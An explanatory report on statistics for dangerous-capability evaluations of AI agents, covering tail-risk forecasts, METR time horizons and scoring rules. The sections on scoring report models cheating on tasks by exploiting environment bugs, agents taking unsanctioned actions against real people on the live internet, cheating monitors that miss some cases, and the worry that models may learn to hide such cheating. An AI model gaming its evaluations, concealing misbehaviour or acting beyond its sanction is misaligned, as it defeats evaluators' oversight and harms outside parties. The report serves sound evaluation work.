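Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size, model and substance, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true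 value were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other harmful answers.

The method assumes that test queries resemble those in deployment. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that the line can bend upward beyond the test data, and that a small test may miss a rare but especially effective kind of prompt. If one prompt in 300 is of that kind, a test of 44 prompts has an 86% chance of including none (author's calculation).

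Other researchers make rare failures more common during sampling, then correct the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights the results to match the original. With 500 samples, this method can estimate the probability of harmful answers that occur about once in 10,000 tries. It works for one query at a time, so the evaluator still has to decide which queries to test.

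A search for the most harmful query gives a different kind of worst case. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated attacks can find extreme failures but don't show how probable they are. For a determined attacker who can run the same search, the result for the worst query found is the relevant figure. For accidents among ordinary users, the evaluator needs the probability that anyone would send that query, because a search can find failures too rare to occur in normal use.

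## Time horizons: fitting success against task length

Pass@k, pass^k and worst-case success are all percentages of a set of tasks, so they depend on how hard those tasks are. A weak agent on easy tasks and a strong agent on hard ones can both score 50%. A time horizon puts both agents on a common scale by measuring each task by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR introduced the statistic in 2025 and usually reports the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. Task length is a measure of difficulty rather than of how long the agent works, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

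### From human times to a curve

The version of METR's suite that it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours. To find each task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are usually about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. The professionals are new to the project each task involves, so someone who already knew it would be faster.

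The agent then makes independent runs at each task, usually six or eight, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR chooses the scaffold beforehand using a separate set of tasks, and reviewers check the runs for cheating before the results count.

Some tasks are near-copies of others, so METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, rather than 16 as it would under equal weights.

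Next METR fits a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The same curve is easier to read as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

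p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

When a task is ten times as long, the agent's odds of success fall to a tenth if β = 1 and to about a quarter if β = 0.6 (author's calculation). METR fits h and β separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable after weighting.

Finally, METR computes a confidence interval for the horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap. The software draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks from each chosen family in the same way, then draws from the agent's runs on each chosen task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. Sampling by family matters because an agent that is good at one task in a family is likely to be good at the others, so treating the tasks as independent evidence would make the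 interval too narrow.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at different reliability levels

Once METR has h and β, the horizon at any reliability p follows by rearranging the curve:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had the longest horizon METR had measured when METR published a study of its own method that March. The model's 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, 10.3 times its 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That ratio implies a β of about 0.594. With that β, the formula gives the horizon at any other success level (author's calculations).

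| Reliability | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 124 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

If a developer set its danger threshold at tasks that take a skilled person an eight-hour working day, Opus 4.6 would be above it at 50% reliability and far below it at 80%, based on the same runs. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can also have different 80% horizons. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 47 minutes, more than three times that of Opus 4.6 (author's calculation).

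The 99% row is unreliable, though the arithmetic is right. The 19-second figure is extrapolated from a two-parameter curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, not from a measured 99% success rate on 19-second tasks. At the far end of the curve, small changes in slope have very large effects on the estimate.

The slope depends heavily on the few occasions when agents fail tasks that should be trivial. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on such tasks, and maximum likelihood estimation heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so these failures make the fitted slope shallower. METR demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered data describe a strictly better agent, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. Its 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds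 to about 4 minutes (author's calculation).

Measuring 99% reliability directly would be hard too. The suite contains 66 very short tasks. If the scorer for one of them always returned a fail, a perfect agent would score 98.5% on the set (author's calculation). METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. Broken tasks would also have much more influence on the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other, but a similar growth trend wouldn't show how long the 99% horizon is.

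### One success in six

An evaluator worried about an attacker who can retry might instead want a horizon for at least one success in six runs. If every run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, an agent would have an even chance of at least one success in six when its chance per run was 10.9%, because 0.891^6 is 0.5. Putting 10.9% into the formula for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 410 hours, or ten working weeks (author's calculation).

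That number is badly wrong because an agent may always solve some tasks of a given length and never solve others, as GPT-5's results showed. Nguyen and Fithian checked this across METR's whole dataset and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. If runs were independent draws from the fitted curves, about 60% would be.

The results of Opus 4.6 on long tasks show the same thing. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With six independent runs per task, the fitted curve would predict at least one success on about 94% to 99% of tasks between 8 and 30 hours long, and six successes out of six on 3% at most (author's calculation). The actual shares were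 74% and 21%. The model may be unable to solve the other five tasks, no matter how many attempts it gets.

The 410-hour estimate can be roughly corrected. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who fitted a curve to the chance of four successes in four runs. Averaged over models, the 50% horizon on this curve was only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If runs were independent, it would have been 16 times shorter for an agent with the slope of Opus 4.6. Using Zhao's statistical model to convert the 2.4 ratio into a figure for at least one success in six runs reduces the estimate from 410 hours to about 28 (author's calculations). The ratio is an average over models and may not fit Opus 4.6 well, so 28 hours is still a guess, though a better one than 410. An evaluator who wants this statistic should record whether each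 task was solved at least once and fit the curve to those results.

### How analysis choices move the result

METR ran the March 2026 study after finding a mistake in its software. The fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, a standard technique called regularization, but the penalty was strong enough to make every curve slightly too shallow. A curve that is too shallow overstates a strong model's 50% horizon. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

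METR also tried eleven defensible alternatives to its curve, including curves with fatter tails, a ceiling of 99.5% on success and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then left out one task family at a time and tested how well each method predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. METR's own method did worse, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

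The choice of tasks made as much difference as the curve. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. Dropping them changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks, so the successes seem real. Even so, the drop shows that a handful of tasks can add several hours to a horizon.

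Human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose recorded times are too long, and an agent that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. In one crude test, treating every task above 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

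METR also used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds artificial noise to the human times, records how the horizon changes as the noise grows, and follows that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6, with a 99% column added to show how much less stable that horizon is. The 99% figures, the 80% figures in the first three rows, and the 50% figure for the shared slope were calculated for this report from METR's results.

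| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 19 s |
| One slope shared by all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 22 s |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 71 s |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 79 s |

If the threshold is 8 hours at 50% reliability, the model exceeds it in the first two rows and falls below it in the other three. None of these analyses is unreasonable. METR warns against relying on the noise adjustment in particular, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

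Every figure in the 50% column lies within the original 95% confidence interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, although the last figure is barely inside it. The interval already reflects the selection of tasks, which METR regards as the largest source of statistical uncertainty. Because the interval extends both below and above 8 hours, a developer with an 8-hour threshold could not have ruled out either verdict on this evidence.

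Most of these adjustments lower the 50% horizon, but one raises it. METR records only the times of people who succeeded. Those who gave up or got the wrong answer would probably have needed longer, so the recorded lengths of hard tasks may be too short. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included failed human attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The re-analysis also considered an error shared by all the human times, which would occur if METR's professionals were unusually fast or slow. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Confidence intervals calculated only from the choice of tasks and runs don't include this uncertainty.

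### A flat stretch in the middle of the scale

To fit its curve, METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and fitted its shape to the data, requiring only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. Their fuller version also allows each task's difficulty to differ from what its length would suggest.

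The fitted curve is mostly close to straight, but it is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for these models than one that takes two minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though the two increases look identical on METR's chart.

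The new curves predicted held-out results better than the older method on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which mostly date from the GPT-4 era. Some of those models' horizon estimates moved outside METR's published intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models.

The flat stretch still affects current models' horizons at higher reliability levels. In the earlier table, Opus 4.6 has a 90% horizon of 18 minutes and a 95% horizon of 5 minutes, both within the flat stretch. If tasks of these lengths are about equally hard, a small change in the model's overall ability could greatly change its 90% horizon, and a threshold of, say, 10 minutes would have little meaning.

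Nguyen and Fithian also extracted an ability score for each model without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore rank models well by ability even if the hours are slightly inaccurate. That is enough to tell which of two models is more capable, but judging whether a model has crossed a threshold stated in hours requires accurate hours.

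The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that it had little relation to whether models succeeded when METR tried the method on questions about videos. To measure a time horizon for laboratory biology, an evaluator would first have to show that longer tasks there are harder for the model. If they aren't, the curve is flat and the point where it crosses 50% is close to arbitrary.

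### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR's logistic curve is a convenient description without a theory behind it. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed one. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call that chance the hazard. With a constant hazard, success decays like a radioactive element:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

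If an agent's hazard of failure is constant over the length of a task, its 50% horizon is its half-life. Ord observed that this model explained METR's early data well. It also has the advantage that the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1.4% of it. For a 12-hour half-life, they would be about 3 hours 50 minutes and 10 minutes (author's calculations). METR's fit for Opus 4.6 gives an 80% horizon of 70 minutes and a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, so the constant-hazard curve falls too slowly at first and too fast later to match it.

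Zhao reports how the debate moved on. In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1 the hazard is constant, and when it is below 1 the hazard appears to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord then withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

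Zhao shows that the curve cannot support that conclusion either. An agent could have a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard on each task. It would then fail in 27% of all runs in the first hour, 20% of the remaining runs in the second, and less than 5% of the remaining runs in the ninth (author's calculations). The hazard seems to fall only because the runs that last that long are mostly on the easier tasks. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

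Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant on each task, two runs at a task of length t carry the same total risk as one run at a task of length 2t, so the 50% horizon for succeeding twice in a row should be exactly half the ordinary horizon. It should be less than half if the hazard falls during a task and more than half if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. For the ten leading models in the newer dataset, the median two-run horizon was about 70% of the ordinary one (author's calculation from Zhao's estimate), which points towards a rising hazard, as would happen if errors compound. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard.

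The result is fragile because it assumes that difficulty varies among short tasks as it does among long ones, and when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten models differed clearly from a constant hazard. The pattern could also arise because a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. Zhao suggests checking this by testing versions of the same task at several lengths, which METR's suite doesn't include.

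The dispute matters for judging danger because retries overcome random slips but don't help with tasks beyond the agent's ability. Both kinds of failure can produce the same horizon curve.

### Human reliability as the standard

A fixed reliability level is arbitrary, and people don't meet the higher levels on long tasks. Evaluators can instead compare the agent with skilled people attempting the same tasks and report the task length at which its success rate drops below theirs.

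A comparison of people and models could look quite different from what their time horizons suggest. Zhao quotes Hamilton's κ for the people in METR's data as about 0.37, well below any leading model's, which means human success falls much more gradually as tasks get longer. For example, a person with a κ of 0.37 and an agent with a κ of 0.8 could both succeed half the time on 10-hour tasks, but the person would succeed more often on longer ones (author's calculations).

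| Task length | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 74% | 90% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 20% | 1% |

The agent and the person in this example have equal 50% horizons, but the agent is more reliable on short tasks and nearly useless on the longest ones. The person's 99% horizon would be 0.4 seconds (author's calculation), which is meaningless for the same reason as the 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. A developer who required 99% reliability before calling an agent dangerous would be setting a standard that, on these curves, no human expert has met.

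The human data make a fair comparison difficult. METR's professionals could decline tasks, and METR's model doesn't account for those who tried and failed. Their failures may reflect patience and pay as much as ability. A fair comparison would need many more human attempts on the long tasks, where attempts cost the most, with the same time limits and incentives for everyone.

### Levels near the end of a task suite

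A curve can locate the 50% point well only if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that point. As models improve, the point moves towards the longest tasks and then past them. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer rose only from 14 to 31. Within months, leading models were solving most of them. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

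Several of the problems already described get worse for the longest tasks. People fail or decline these tasks most often, so more of their lengths are guesses. Almost no tasks lie beyond the 50% point to constrain the curve, so its slope depends on results from much shorter tasks, including occasional failures on trivial ones. When a bootstrap sample leaves out a few of the tasks that the model failed, the fitted horizon can rise sharply. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, although no task in the suite was half that long.

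The trend over many models is more robust than the individual horizons. METR measures it as a doubling time, the number of months the longest horizon takes to double, and many errors cancel out in that calculation. If every human time were recorded at twice its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, including those that shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

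Errors in recorded task length that grow with the length of the task bias the estimated rate of progress. If METR tended to assign its strongest professionals to its hardest tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for the data it would need.

A trend fitted to only the latest models is no more reliable than the horizon estimates for those models. Cotra gives the horizon of Opus 4.5 as about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with a horizon of 12 hours. Those two points imply a doubling every two months. If the private-task figure of 7 hours is used for Opus 4.6 and the Opus 4.5 figure is unchanged, the doubling time is nearly five months (author's calculations).

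Fast growth also makes errors in the estimated horizon less important for some purposes. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 misdates the crossing of a threshold by about four months (author's calculation). A policymaker planning several years ahead can tolerate that error, but a developer deciding whether to release a model next week can't, because that decision depends on the horizon itself.

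### Current horizons

METR replaced the saturated part of its task suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year, and the longest would pass 100 hours in about seven months (author's calculations). According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so the recent pace is much faster.

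The November figure of 27 hours can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because the tasks are different. In March, Cotra guessed that agents would reach more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 on tasks like those in the old suite. The November figure doesn't show that her guess was too high, since the same models might do much better on the old kind of task if anyone could build long enough ones. A safety framework that states a threshold in hours therefore also has to name the task suite.

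The update also tries to measure work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It also asked models to grade philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. A single time horizon based on tasks a program can score leaves out these weaknesses.

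Critics think the gap between such tasks and ordinary work is very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with horizons based on what OpenAI and Google have reported about their internal research tasks. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from models' scores on a broader capability index. But real research tasks are also messier than test tasks, with unclear goals and much background to absorb, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks. How much this matters for danger depends on the harm. Breaking into a server has a clear goal and an immediate sign of success, so it is more like METR's tasks than most research is.

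Time horizons may also become less informative as they get longer. METR counts only tasks that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task repeated, not as a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that most projects lasting months can be divided up, which is how teams manage them. If some agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces of work and others could plan and assign the pieces, a two-week horizon might differ little from a one-year horizon. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, a project made of separable parts would be much shorter than one that a single person has to understand as a whole.

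## Which runs count as successes

Every statistic described so far is computed from a table of passes and fails, so the rule for scoring a single run affects them all. The rule is hardest to choose when an agent cheats, completes only part of a task, or is given a faulty task.

Suppose an agent makes six runs at each of three tasks. On task 1 it succeeds honestly four times and cheats twice. On task 2 it fails four times and cheats twice. On task 3 it cheats every time. If all the cheating runs appear to succeed, the evaluator could report any row of this table (author's calculations).

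| Treatment of cheating runs | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as failures | 22% | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Dropped | 50% | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Counted as successes | 78% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Task 3 disappears from the middle row because dropping the cheating runs leaves no data for it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

The same problem arose when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. With METR's ReAct scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

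| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The last horizon is at least 24 times the first. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress (author's calculations).

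The gap is so large because dropping the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks that strongly affect the estimate. The agent's score on those tasks is therefore 0% or 100%, depending on whether cheating runs count as failures or successes. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so a 270-hour horizon is an extrapolation to nine times that length.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement, and instead based its verdict on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

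That evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, because the scores came from the developer and a model could depart from the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That comparison fits METR's verdict, but it relies on one of the figures METR declined to trust. METR's agreement with OpenAI also required OpenAI to approve the report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

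### Faulty tasks and a smaller effect from cheating

The scoring rule mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers decided that 14 involved cheating. Marking those 14 as failures gave the published horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, an increase of about 40% from fewer than 4% of the runs (author's calculation).

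Faulty tasks can cause the opposite error by failing an agent that did nothing wrong. Removing the seven suspect tasks mentioned earlier raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting the cheating runs as successes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.

None of these changes affected METR's verdict. METR was assessing whether AI could speed up AI research more than tenfold or sustain itself outside human control, and it thought even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fall on both sides of 20 hours depending on the scoring rule, so the same test would have given different answers (author's comparison).

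Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, the same proportion as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Faulty tasks may therefore have little effect on a comparison between two models, but they can greatly affect whether a model crosses a fixed threshold.

Evaluators tend to look for faulty tasks among failed runs and for cheating among successful ones. Correcting failures usually raises the result and correcting successes usually lowers it, so an evaluator who checks one group more thoroughly than the other will bias the verdict. METR looks for both faulty tasks and cheating. It flags possible cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide how to score the flagged runs.

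Searches for cheating can miss cases. METR's monitor, for example, caught 95% of known cheating examples from other models. The few missed cases would barely change pass@1 but could greatly inflate pass@100, as other scoring errors do.

Cheating is also common in tests of hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate in AISI's tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI manually reviews the records of its runs before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge those results contain no undetected cheating.

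### Whether a cheating run shows a dangerous ability

The main argument for marking cheating runs as failures is that they don't show the skill being tested. If an agent finds a ten-minute shortcut through a 20-hour task, its success is poor evidence that it can do 20 hours of work. The shortcut may also exist only in the test. NIST found three cases where GPT-5 solved a practice hacking challenge by finding a solution online. That approach would not help against a target nobody had written about.

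But a cheating run doesn't show that the agent lacks the skill either, because it might have solved the task as intended if the shortcut had been closed. Marking the run as a failure can therefore underestimate a dangerous capability, which is the more worrying error when the result informs a decision about safeguards.

Cheating can also reveal a different ability that matters for risk. Finding and exploiting a flaw the designers overlooked is a large part of hacking. If the concern is that an AI will act against its developer's wishes, its willingness to break rules matters too. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. An evaluator who recorded those runs only as failures would leave out the unsanctioned action, which is the most important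 thing about them.

For a capability threshold, it is reasonable to count a run that used a shortcut as a success if the shortcut would work outside the evaluation. Entering a practice network through an unplanned weakness would count, because that is what an attacker wants to do, but finding the expected answer in the test's own files would not, though it may show a skill that deserves a separate test.

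The best remedy is to fix the flaw and repeat the runs. If there isn't time, the evaluator can report the cheating rate and, as METR did, the result under each rule. For pass@1, marking all the cheating runs as failures and then as successes gives lower and upper limits on what honest attempts would have scored, provided that reviewers found all the cheating. Dropping the cheating runs gives the right figure only if the agent would have succeeded on them as often as it did on its honest runs.

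A time horizon doesn't have such firm limits, because of how the curve is fitted. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell.

A low cheating rate can mean that cheating went undetected. METR took some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior being overt enough to detect, and said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it. Hidden cheating would also count as honest success, so a model that got better at hiding it would appear both more capable and better behaved.

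### Partial credit in simulated attacks

An evaluator also has to decide how to count an honest run that stops partway. One example is AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network, which Mythos Preview took over in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives enough detail to summarize those ten attempts in three ways.

| Measure | Claude Mythos Preview | As a percentage |
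|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 22 of 32 | 69% |
| Best attempt | 32 of 32 | 100% |
| Full completions | 3 of 10 attempts | 30% |

If a developer set its threshold at 50%, the model would be above it on the first two measures and below it on the third.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps doesn't describe a typical attempt. The model completed about 220 steps over ten attempts, and the three full completions account for 96 of them, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps (author's calculation). That is only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and never finished. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three full completions.

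The average number of steps completed can show progress before any model finishes the attack. It also gets more information from a small number of attempts. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and three of the twenty succeeded, one model would have all three successes about 21% of the time (author's calculation), so completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6.

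Averaging the steps completed gives every step equal weight, even though some are harder or more harmful than others. An agent that completes half the steps may have done no damage. But counting only full completions would understate the danger if an attacker could steal valuable data without taking over the whole network.

A stalled attempt also reveals little about how the model would do on later steps. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such results can't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Starting agents at later stages, as in the milestone method, would help distinguish these explanations.

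Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never completed it. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

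AISI then tested a newer version of the model and published the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Simulation | Measure | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate network | Best attempt | complete | complete |
| Corporate network | Full completions | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Best attempt | incomplete | complete |
| Cooling Tower | Full completions | none | 3 of 10 |

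On the corporate network, the best attempt can't show improvement because the first version already reached the maximum. On Cooling Tower, the best attempt goes from incomplete to complete, which makes the improvement look decisive even though the newer version still failed seven of its ten attempts. The completion rate shows a change on both simulations, but it is imprecise. If the two versions were equally good on the corporate network and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, one or the other would lead by at least six to three about 37% of the time (author's calculation).

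All three measures also leave out whether a defender would have noticed the attack. AISI did not penalize actions that would trigger security alerts. If it had ended each attempt at the first alert, the same model might have completed fewer steps and fewer full attacks.

### Pass marks on graded scores

To calculate pass@k or pass^k from graded scores, an evaluator has to choose a pass mark, and the choice can change which agent looks better. Suppose agents C and D each make three runs at one task. C scores 0.78 every time, while D scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60.

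| Pass mark | Passed at least once | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | C and D | C and D |
| 0.75 | C and D | C only |
| 0.90 | D only | neither |

Agent C looks more reliable when the pass mark is 0.75, but agent D looks more capable when it is 0.90. Agent D also has the higher average score, 0.83 against 0.78 (author's calculations).

Claw-Eval, the test of agents that use unreliable services, has a pass mark of 0.75. The table shows Ye and colleagues' results for four models on 199 office and consultation tasks, with three runs per task.

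| Model | Average score | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4% | 82.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% | 82.9% | 57.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 tie for first on pass@3, one task ahead of Opus 4.6 (author's calculation). Opus 4.6 has the highest pass^3 of the four models, and Gemini has the lowest. Sonnet 4.6 has the highest average score.

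Ye and colleagues recalculated the pass^3 ranking with other pass marks and compared each result with the ranking at 0.75. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The correlation was at least 0.89 for pass marks of 0.70 and 0.80, but fell to 0.80 at a pass mark of 0.60 and to 0.74 at 0.90. The 14 models form 91 pairs, so a correlation of 0.74 means that roughly 12 pairs changed order (this report's calculation, ignoring ties). They don't report the same comparison for pass@3.

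Raising the pass mark can change a danger verdict without changing how the models rank. It can lower but never raise each model's pass@k and pass^k, so every model could fall below a fixed threshold. The pass mark therefore needs to reflect how much of the task someone would have to complete to cause harm.

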